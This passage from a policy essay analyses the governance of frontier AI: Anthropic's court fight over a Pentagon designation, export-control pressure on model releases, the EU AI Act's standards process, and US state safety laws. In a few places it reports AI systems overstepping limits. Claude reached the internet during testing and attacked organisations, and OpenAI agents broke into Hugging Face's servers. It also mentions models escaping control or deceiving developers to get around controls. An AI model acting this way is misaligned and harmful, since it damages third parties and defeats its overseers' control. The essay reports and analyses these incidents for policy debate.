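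The majority wrote that it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both readings of the statutes can stand. The two courts' views on motive are harder to reconcile because both concern the same officials' conduct in the same week. The majority's explanation accounts well for a decision to stop using Claude, but not for Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, which would not have made any military system safer. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law, so it had less reason to address that order.

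Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate", which appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", covers only deceptive and subversive acts. Bot Mutiny reports that she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

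That warning describes the main weakness in the majority's reading. Every lab decides through training what its model will refuse, so under a definition that ignores motive, every lab counts as manipulating its product. The secretary could then designate almost any AI supplier and would only have to explain why that supplier's training created a risk. Hegseth's post about cutting all commercial ties is a reason to doubt the majority's possible reply that judges should expect the secretary to use such a power sensibly.

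### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. Anthropic complains that he justified skipping the required notice with a single sentence about urgency, and that it received less protection than groups the government accuses of foreign terrorism. It also repeats its retaliation claim, relying on Hegseth's words and Lin's findings.

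The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed its chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on, but the 2–1 split and the conflict with Lin's findings also make a rehearing more likely.

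The Pentagon has been moving work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the result of the appeal. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work had already moved, and that he expected the rest to follow within weeks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Winning the appeal would remove a damaging label and might let Anthropic compete for military work again, but it would not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything.

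Other parts of the government kept dealing with the company. In April Amodei held talks at the White House about using Mythos, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was already deploying it. Lin thought the government would probably not have sought such help from a company it suspected of sabotage.

### Who should set the limits?

No court has said who should decide how the military uses AI. Lin opened her March opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, by describing the disagreement as an important public debate, but the case before her was about whether the government had unlawfully punished a critic. The D.C. Circuit decided that Hegseth could exclude a supplier under a purchasing law. It did not hold that Anthropic must sell Claude for every lawful use, or that the uses Anthropic feared would be wise.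 Anthropic can still insist on its limits, and the Pentagon can buy from another company.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the Pentagon faces when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, likewise warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

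This practical worry supports a democratic one. Voters elected the president and the Senate confirmed Hegseth, while nobody outside Anthropic chose Amodei. In Erman and Furendal's terms, the officials are democratic agents and the company is not one, however good its reasons. If every supplier attached its own list of forbidden uses, the armed forces would have to follow many different private rules that no voter could change. This argument should matter to anyone who objects to a lab deciding alone who may use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic also set its two military limits alone.

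The counterargument is that refusing to sell is different from governing. Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with another company's model, and other companies were willing to supply one. Drug manufacturers provide a precedent. In 2016 Pfizer announced controls to keep American prisons from using its products in lethal injections, even though state legislatures had authorised the death penalty. Some states had difficulty carrying out executions and turned to other drugs or methods. The refusals affected public policy, but the states kept the power to make it.

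Those legislatures had voted for the death penalty, but in Anthropic's case Congress had never voted on whether AI may select human targets. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, which a defence secretary can rewrite. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Surveillance law is older and more detailed, yet it gives agencies considerable freedom to buy personal data that companies have collected, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a record of someone's life.

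"Any lawful use" therefore leaves the decision to the legislature only where the legislature has made a rule, and to the executive everywhere else. European legislators have not settled the matter either, since the EU's AI Act, as Constantin notes, does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Trump filled part of the gap himself with a June memorandum that barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. The rule addresses the Pentagon's fear of interference more directly than the designation did, and it applies to every supplier instead of singling one out. But it protects only the government's access to a model, so the public gained no new protection from the uses that Anthropic had objected to.

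### Permission to release a model

The executive branch also became involved in public releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. With early access, agencies can still look for dangerous abilities and repair their own systems before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic had given its chosen partners similar early access to Mythos Preview.

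On 12 June the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary access and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers did not get them back until 1 July. Developers in India lost access overnight, according to Constantin. OpenAI then received a government request too, and it limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Under a licensing system, a company must normally ask permission before it acts, and an official may refuse. No statute requires an American lab to ask before it releases a model, but once the government has shown that it can force a model off the market, a lab has a strong reason to find out what officials think before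 it releases the next one. This reverses the relationship Lindblom described, in which ministers tried to anticipate how investors would react.

Export controls suit this purpose because Congress made them flexible. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners and exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary rules under which courts review government agencies. The exemption is harder to justify for a product that millions of people use for everyday work than for a shipment of missile parts, where a public hearing could reveal secrets or come too late. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon's designation in two courts, but a lab challenging an export restriction would have fewer legal grounds.

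Defenders of the administration can fairly object to the word "licensing". The Commerce Department was using a power that Congress had given it in the export law, and OpenAI agreed to a request, not an order. A model that could help criminals break into hospitals or power stations might also require action within days, and Congress rarely moves that fast. The government also didn't take control of every release, since OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly in September.

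Those points justify an emergency power better than a continuing system of informal approval. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, can also refuse permission, but Parliament debated and limited that power. An American lab has no equivalent law setting out what would satisfy the government. Even under China's far more restrictive system, a company can read what it must submit. US officials were still declining in early November to disclose information about the American arrangement, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, an article in The Information.

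Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it was fighting the company in two courts. The restriction may have been unrelated to that dispute, and the government has a genuine interest in the security of powerful models. If the criteria were published, outsiders could check whether they justified treating Anthropic's models differently from OpenAI's.

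### Congress and the state's monopoly

The Pentagon dispute mostly supports Beck's remark that the state keeps its monopoly over military policy. Anthropic could withhold its consent, but it could not stop the military from using another supplier's model as it wanted, and most of the classified work had moved within about seven months.

But the monopoly depended on that other supplier. An army that orders a tank writes the specification and pays for the development, whereas Claude began as a commercial product, and the Pentagon had to adapt it and negotiate over rules Anthropic had written. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, try to compel a company to supply a model, or have the Pentagon build one at enormous cost. Competition between the labs, which had also led Anthropic to loosen its safety framework, allowed the Pentagon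 to avoid those options.

Beck treats the state here as a single actor, which obscures who within it gained power. The executive had statutes to act under, because Congress had passed the purchasing laws of 2010 and 2018 and the export law of 2018. But legislators were thinking of foreign saboteurs and sensitive exports, and no company sold anything like Claude when they voted. Katsas and Henderson had to argue over a single verb to work out what Congress would have wanted. Mythen noticed a similar shift of power to the executive after 11 September 2001.

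The labs have lost some freedom over when they release a model and to whom, and those that supply the military have lost more. Labs still decide what to train and how their models behave for everyone else. The decisions they lost went mostly to the president and his appointees, who at least have to face voters, so the change partly answers Beck's complaint. But voters cannot judge the approval process because they have not seen its rules, and Congress did not vote on it.

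Executive decisions can also be easy to overturn. Merkel's 2011 reactor order failed in court, while the Bundestag's exit law mostly survived. Lin's ruling similarly went against Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. A later president can also cancel whatever the courts leave in place by signing an order, including the June rule that stops suppliers from altering military models and the framework for seeing new models before release.

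## What does the EU AI Act decide, and what does it leave to companies and standards bodies?

Elected politicians voted on the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 on 13 March 2024, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, agreed to it in May. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the law in 2021 and now enforces much of it.

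Parliament and the Council banned particular practices in some articles of the AI Act. In others, they required "appropriate" accuracy or an "acceptable" level of risk, and left somebody else to decide what those words mean in practice.

| Rules | Articles | Who makes the main choice | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 5 | Parliament and the Council | Since February 2025 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | 5, as amended in 2026 | Parliament and the Council | Since 2 December 2026 |
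| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 50 | Parliament and the Council | Since August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 53 and 55 | The company, under the Commission's supervision | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | 8 to 15 | Standards bodies, then the company | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

### What the legislators banned

Article 5 bans practices that the legislators considered unacceptable. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Under Article 99, a company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

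The hardest bargaining was over police use of live face recognition in public places. Parliament wanted to ban it outright, while national governments wanted exceptions and got them. Police may use it to look for kidnap victims, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in certain serious crimes, but only if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority approves. Critics think these exceptions are too wide, but elected politicians debated them before the law passed, and the text is public.

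The newest ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It was not among the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. Around the new year, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, posted many sexualised pictures of real women and some children on the social network X, and members of Parliament demanded a ban. In the European Parliament's June 2026 press release, *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped to steer the amendments through, said he was proud that Parliament had "fought for the ban". The new provisions of Article 5 took effect on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

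The provisional agreement in May covered companies that sell a system for making such images and people who deploy one for that purpose. It also covered companies that sell a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image generator is harder to judge than an app made to undress people in photographs, because its maker first decides which filters are reasonable, and a regulator or court may disagree only after the images have spread.

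Article 5 largely meets the test of whether a legislature has taken back a decision, since it bans particular uses of a technology. It is less certain that the bans will hold, because anyone can download the weights of some image generators and run them at home, and the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. National criminal law has to deal with those users.

Parliament and the Council also decided, in Article 50, that chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI and that deepfakes must be labelled. These rules took effect in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

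No ban in Article 5 limits how capable a model may become. The obligations for a lab that trains a much more powerful model than its last one are elsewhere in the Act.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models. Parliament and the Council added one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. ChatGPT had made these models famous by the time negotiations ended. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The final text imposes binding duties, but the way companies fulfil them keeps much of what the three countries proposed.

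Article 53 applies to almost every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it made the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of free, open models are exempt from some of these duties.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or ten million billion billion. Legislators chose this threshold, but it only determines which companies have extra duties, and a lab may exceed it a hundredfold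 without asking for permission.

Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or how much remaining risk would require a lab to stop. Article 56 leaves such details to a code of practice, which was published in July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for AI, appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment on successive drafts, and model providers also had separate workshops with the experts.

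Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it that summer, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, and must show the Commission in some other way that it does. Signing is therefore easier for most companies, and it lets them know in advance what they have to do.

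The safety chapter names four dangers that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the company defines levels, mostly by what a model can do, and explains which it considers acceptable and why. It may continue to develop or sell a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. It must also send the AI Office its safety framework and, before release, a report on the model.

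The company therefore sets the acceptable level of risk. By contrast, Britain's Parliament itself set the 14-day limit on embryo research. The experts who wrote the Code left the limit to companies because scientists do not agree on how to measure a model's danger, and a limit written in 2025 might already be useless or harmful. Those are reasons to make the limit easy to change, but a public authority could change it too.

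The Code also leaves companies considerable freedom in how they organise themselves. Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, overseeing it, and providing assurance that it is adequate. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which offers providers a checklist, was still addressing how to interpret this commitment and what they should do first.

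Lawyers call this arrangement regulated self-regulation. The law requires a company to write, publish and follow its own rules but leaves most of their content to the company. Anthropic could once have abandoned its safety framework altogether, and OpenAI could have released a model without reporting its dangers to any public body. Either company would now risk a fine in the EU for doing so. A lab can still loosen its definition of acceptable risk, but it has to give the AI Office its reasons, and officials can challenge them.

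### Why Europe uses private standards

The legislators set requirements for high-risk AI systems but left standards bodies to work out how companies can meet them. High-risk systems are those used in areas where a mistake can seriously harm someone, such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover subjects such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

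The AI Act uses a system that the EU already applies to toys, machinery and lifts. Until the 1980s, European governments tried to agree on laws setting out the technical details of each product, which could take a decade. Since 1985, under the New Approach, legislators have set only "essential requirements", and private standards bodies have written the details as "harmonised standards". The Commission requests these standards, and companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply with the requirements.

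In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the international bodies that set standards for products and company accounts. They showed that even a standard for a plug or a ladder is often more than an engineering matter, because a firm whose product already fits it can carry on while its competitors pay to redesign theirs. Büthe and Mattli argued that technical skill and money do not fully explain which firms get the standards they want. Firms also need to hear about a proposal early and have an effective way to put their case. European firms did well in product standards because their national standards bodies were organised to feed into the international ones, whereas American firms had to work through a fragmented system of competing organisations.

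Harmonised standards have more force than most of the standards in that study, because EU law gives them legal effect. They also absorb uncertainty in Holzer and Sørensen's sense, because a regulator who relies on a standard does not have to work out again what a good test would be.

### How "appropriate" accuracy becomes a number

The Act classes software that picks job applicants for interview as high-risk, and Article 15 requires it to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". The job of deciding what that means passes in steps from the legislators to the company that sells the software.

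1. Parliament and the Council wrote the requirement into Article 15 but gave no figure.
2. The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on accuracy and the other requirements. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.
3. Experts on a joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, write a draft. The national bodies collect comments from the public and normally vote on the final text.
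4. The Commission checks whether the standard meets the legal requirement. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as its European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
5. Once that reference appears, Article 40 gives the standard its legal effect. A system that follows it is "presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission put it in its request.

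The presumption means the company does not have to prove from first principles that its product's accuracy is appropriate. Authorities can still intervene if the product turns out to be dangerous, but they start by assuming that it complies. For most systems of this kind, including hiring software, Article 43 lets the company check its own compliance. A company that sells certain biometric systems needs an outside assessor unless it has followed a harmonised standard in full.

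The difficult choices come in the third step. If 100 of 1,000 applicants could do the job, software that rejects everyone is useless but 90 per cent accurate, because it is right about the other 900. A better program might select 80 of the suitable applicants and 90 of the unsuitable ones. It would get 890 decisions right, or 89 per cent, so a standard that measured only accuracy would rank it below the program that rejects everyone.

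The committee could use a different measure, such as the share of suitable people each program finds, which is 80 per cent for the better program and zero for the other. But that average may hide a difference between men and women. If half of the suitable applicants are women, the better program might find 45 of the 50 men and only 35 of the 50 women. Somebody has to decide whether to test the two groups separately and how large a gap to tolerate. Engineers can calculate the gap, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it a society should accept.

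A standards committee can set a minimum accuracy figure or prescribe a procedure by which each company chooses and justifies its own. A single figure is hardly possible in a standard that must cover both exam marking and border control. If the committee prescribes a procedure, the company that sells hiring software picks the figure. It has to record its reasons and declare the software's accuracy in the instructions, which informs the employer buying it, but job applicants do not choose the software and may never see the instructions.

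The European Commission can reject a standard it considers inadequate, and it has done so. Many companies hoped that an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, would satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. In February 2026, the Commission explained that it had found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because its idea of risk and its overall purpose differed fundamentally from the Act's. A management standard mostly helps an organisation reach its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

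CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a European standard for the purpose, EN 18286, which their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard in support of the Act. It sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision. A quality management system concerns how a company organises and checks its work, so EN 18286 does not limit how many qualified women a hiring program may miss.

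### Who writes the standards?

Nobody outside JTC 21 has a complete picture of who sits on it. The Commission told the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it has no official statistics on the committee's membership. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and participants may not reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

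Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used interviews, public documents and social media to identify 143 members. The group, which campaigns against business influence in the EU, classed 55 per cent of them as representing companies or consultancies, 16 per cent as academics and 9 per cent as civil society. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM, Google and Oracle were among the companies taking part.

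The Commission cites a questionnaire that a group within JTC 21 sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This may conflict less than it seems to with Corporate Europe Observatory's count, which grouped consultants with companies, because some of the same people could have described themselves as independent. Corporate Europe Observatory relied partly on public profiles and the questionnaire relied on people's answers about themselves, so neither count is a proper census. The questionnaire's results are also hard to check because they are on a platform that requires a login.

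A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A large technology company can pay several employees to attend meetings for years, and its subsidiaries can join the national bodies of different countries. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, of which AI is only a part. The consumer organisation ANEC gets €1.37 million. Even so, ANEC has experts in every working group, the trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and an association for small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management.

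Seven Commission officials were registered with the committee in early 2026, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. They explain the law and warn when a draft departs from it, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has made finished standards easier to access. It ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but companies usually still had to buy them, and the standards bodies earned money from the sales. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court overturned the refusal. It found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, as Fortuna (2024) reported for Euronews, since people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

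The ruling helps less while a standard is being written. The Commission argues that a draft is not yet law, so the ruling gives the public no right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. People can comment on a draft when it reaches the enquiry stage, but by then the committee has chosen its approach. They cannot find out who proposed a lenient test, or for which employer, without the documents the Commission says it must withhold.

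Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this in July 2025 and asked for the same rules on interests and balanced membership that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This is a fair objection to banning such experts, but it is not a reason to withhold the names of their employers.

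On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. She still asked the Commission to be more open about how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The standards arrive late

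The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. By the time the Act had passed, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, was already warning of slow progress. Committee members struggled to agree even on which new standards to write and what each should cover. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

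Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, blames the delay partly on the size of the task. He also describes heated arguments among hundreds of experts about working methods and the rules for taking part. They also disagreed about how to balance the Act's deadline against technical quality and broad agreement. Committees that work by consensus are understandably slow, since the losing side can keep arguing.

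In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Small groups would finish six delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on a standard that skips the vote won't be addressed until its next version. The organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary. But companies will be able to rely on the first version in the meantime, and a mistake that people spotted during the enquiry may stay in the standard until the committee revises it.

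The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), giving the late standards as one reason. The rules will now apply to hiring, education, border control and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

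The committee had no vote on the postponement, but its delay affected when an elected legislature's rules would start to protect people. An applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects in 2027 will have fewer rights under the Act than legislators promised in 2024. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties more closely to the standards, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the rules will apply even if the committee is late again.

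The legislators could have kept the original dates and let companies work out what Articles 8 to 15 require. Large companies could have paid lawyers to do that, but small ones would have struggled. A company might also have spent heavily on a test that the standard later ruled out. These are reasonable grounds for delay, but they also show how hard it has become for the EU to apply its own law without the private bodies that write the detailed standards.

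### The case for delegating

The Commission defends the system mainly by pointing to industry's expertise. Turning a legal requirement into a usable test takes people who know how the products work, and most of them are in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so a standard they cannot follow would protect nobody. A committee of legislators would probably have done worse than JTC 21 at designing a test for hiring software.

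This argument is strong for questions about how to measure something and weaker for questions about how much harm to allow. The difficulty is that both come up in the same meetings. Bogiatzis-Gibbons had a similar worry about technical bodies in general. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the real rule-making under the proposed Act would take place in standardisation. Legislators could have kept more of that rule-making, for example by requiring separate accuracy figures for men and women and leaving the committee to decide how to calculate them.

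So far, the AI standards have not supported another common argument for delegation, that it is faster. The first standard took legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. The nudification ban began to apply about eleven months after the public outrage began. The comparison is a little unfair because a ban is much shorter than a technical standard, but it shows that Parliament and the Council can act quickly when they know what they want to forbid.

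Defenders also say that elected bodies keep final control, which is partly true. Parliament or a national government can formally object to a harmonised standard, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. Parliament has more control over some of the Commission's other powers. For example, the Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for the most capable models, but under Article 97 either Parliament or the Council can revoke that power at any time. To cancel a standard, by contrast, they would have to persuade the Commission or amend the Act, and only the Commission can formally propose an amendment.

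Article 41 also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when private standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Even an unused power can give a standards committee a reason to take officials' objections seriously, because the committee knows the Commission might replace its work. But the Commission would need enough experts of its own to make the threat believable. It says it has them, and points to the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts in 2025.

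Private standard-setting under the Act is more accountable than the way German doctors wrote their own rules for IVF in the 1980s, because a public body requests each standard, checks it and can refuse it. Its weakness is that officials review a text after other people have made the main choices in it, often for reasons the public cannot read.

### Enforcement begins

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

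These powers are the closest the EU has to a way of refusing a frontier model. They apply only after release, since a lab needs no permission to release a model, but they have advantages over the informal American approval process. The conditions are set out in a published law, and a company can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice. The Commission would make the decision, and it has at least indirect democratic authority, which a lab lacks.

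The Commission's response to the security incidents of summer 2026 was the first test of the Act's rules, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. It also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

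Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers the two incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

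The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, under which signatories are expected to assess risks while they are still building a model. But Article 55 binds providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the European market. If the models involved in the tests were never for sale there, a court could conclude that the exemption applies.

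The legislators probably wanted the exemption to spare university laboratories and ordinary product development from paperwork. They wrote it before a model under test could break into another company's servers. If the courts read it broadly, the Commission will have little power over a dangerous model until a lab decides to sell it. Anthropic's general releases of new advanced models are on hold, so a model it keeps for its own researchers could remain outside the Act for as long as the company likes.

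## What have American legislatures decided about frontier AI?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so most of American labs' domestic legal duties come from three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Each law requires large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it. None specifies how dangerous a model must be before a lab has to withhold it.

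### Three laws from one template

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing a template, and long passages are identical. The laws cover any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

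All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or by escaping control. The definition does not cover changes to office work or schooling. It also does not cover lawful activities of the federal government, so the laws would not have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon.

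| Duty | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from 2028 | The company |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release | The company |
| Reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | The legislature |
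| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this law | Yes | The legislature |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 | The legislature requires it, but the company wrote most of the rules the auditor checks |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | The legislature |

Each law centres on the framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous ability and the protections it applies. The law does not set the thresholds, so a lab that chose very high ones could probably comply as long as it published them and kept to them. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its present form, requires a description "in detail" but also leaves the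 content to the company.

California's legislators noted in the law itself that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but objected that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently. SB 53 therefore made publishing a framework mandatory. A lab now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false statement about following it, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

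A lab can still loosen its framework, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause, and no official has to agree. The lab has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the change can take effect before the public hears of it.

A large lab must summarise its risk assessments in a report on each new model, but it can publish the report on the day it releases the model. People who find the assessments unconvincing may therefore be unable to object until the model is already on sale.

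The state laws may cover more of what companies do internally than the EU's AI Act does. By default, large labs must send a state agency a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to it. The summaries are confidential, so they inform officials without starting a public debate.

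New York and Illinois also forbid large labs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because they think a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

### Incidents, whistleblowers and auditors

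The legislators set the reporting deadlines themselves, and all three states shorten them to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases that risk.

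OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but no injuries have been reported. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the incident unless officials treated the escape as deception of the last kind. A rule covering every unauthorised break-in by a model would have been easy to write and would have required OpenAI to report this one.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. In Illinois, they may also report to the state's emergency management agency. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In California, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company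 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

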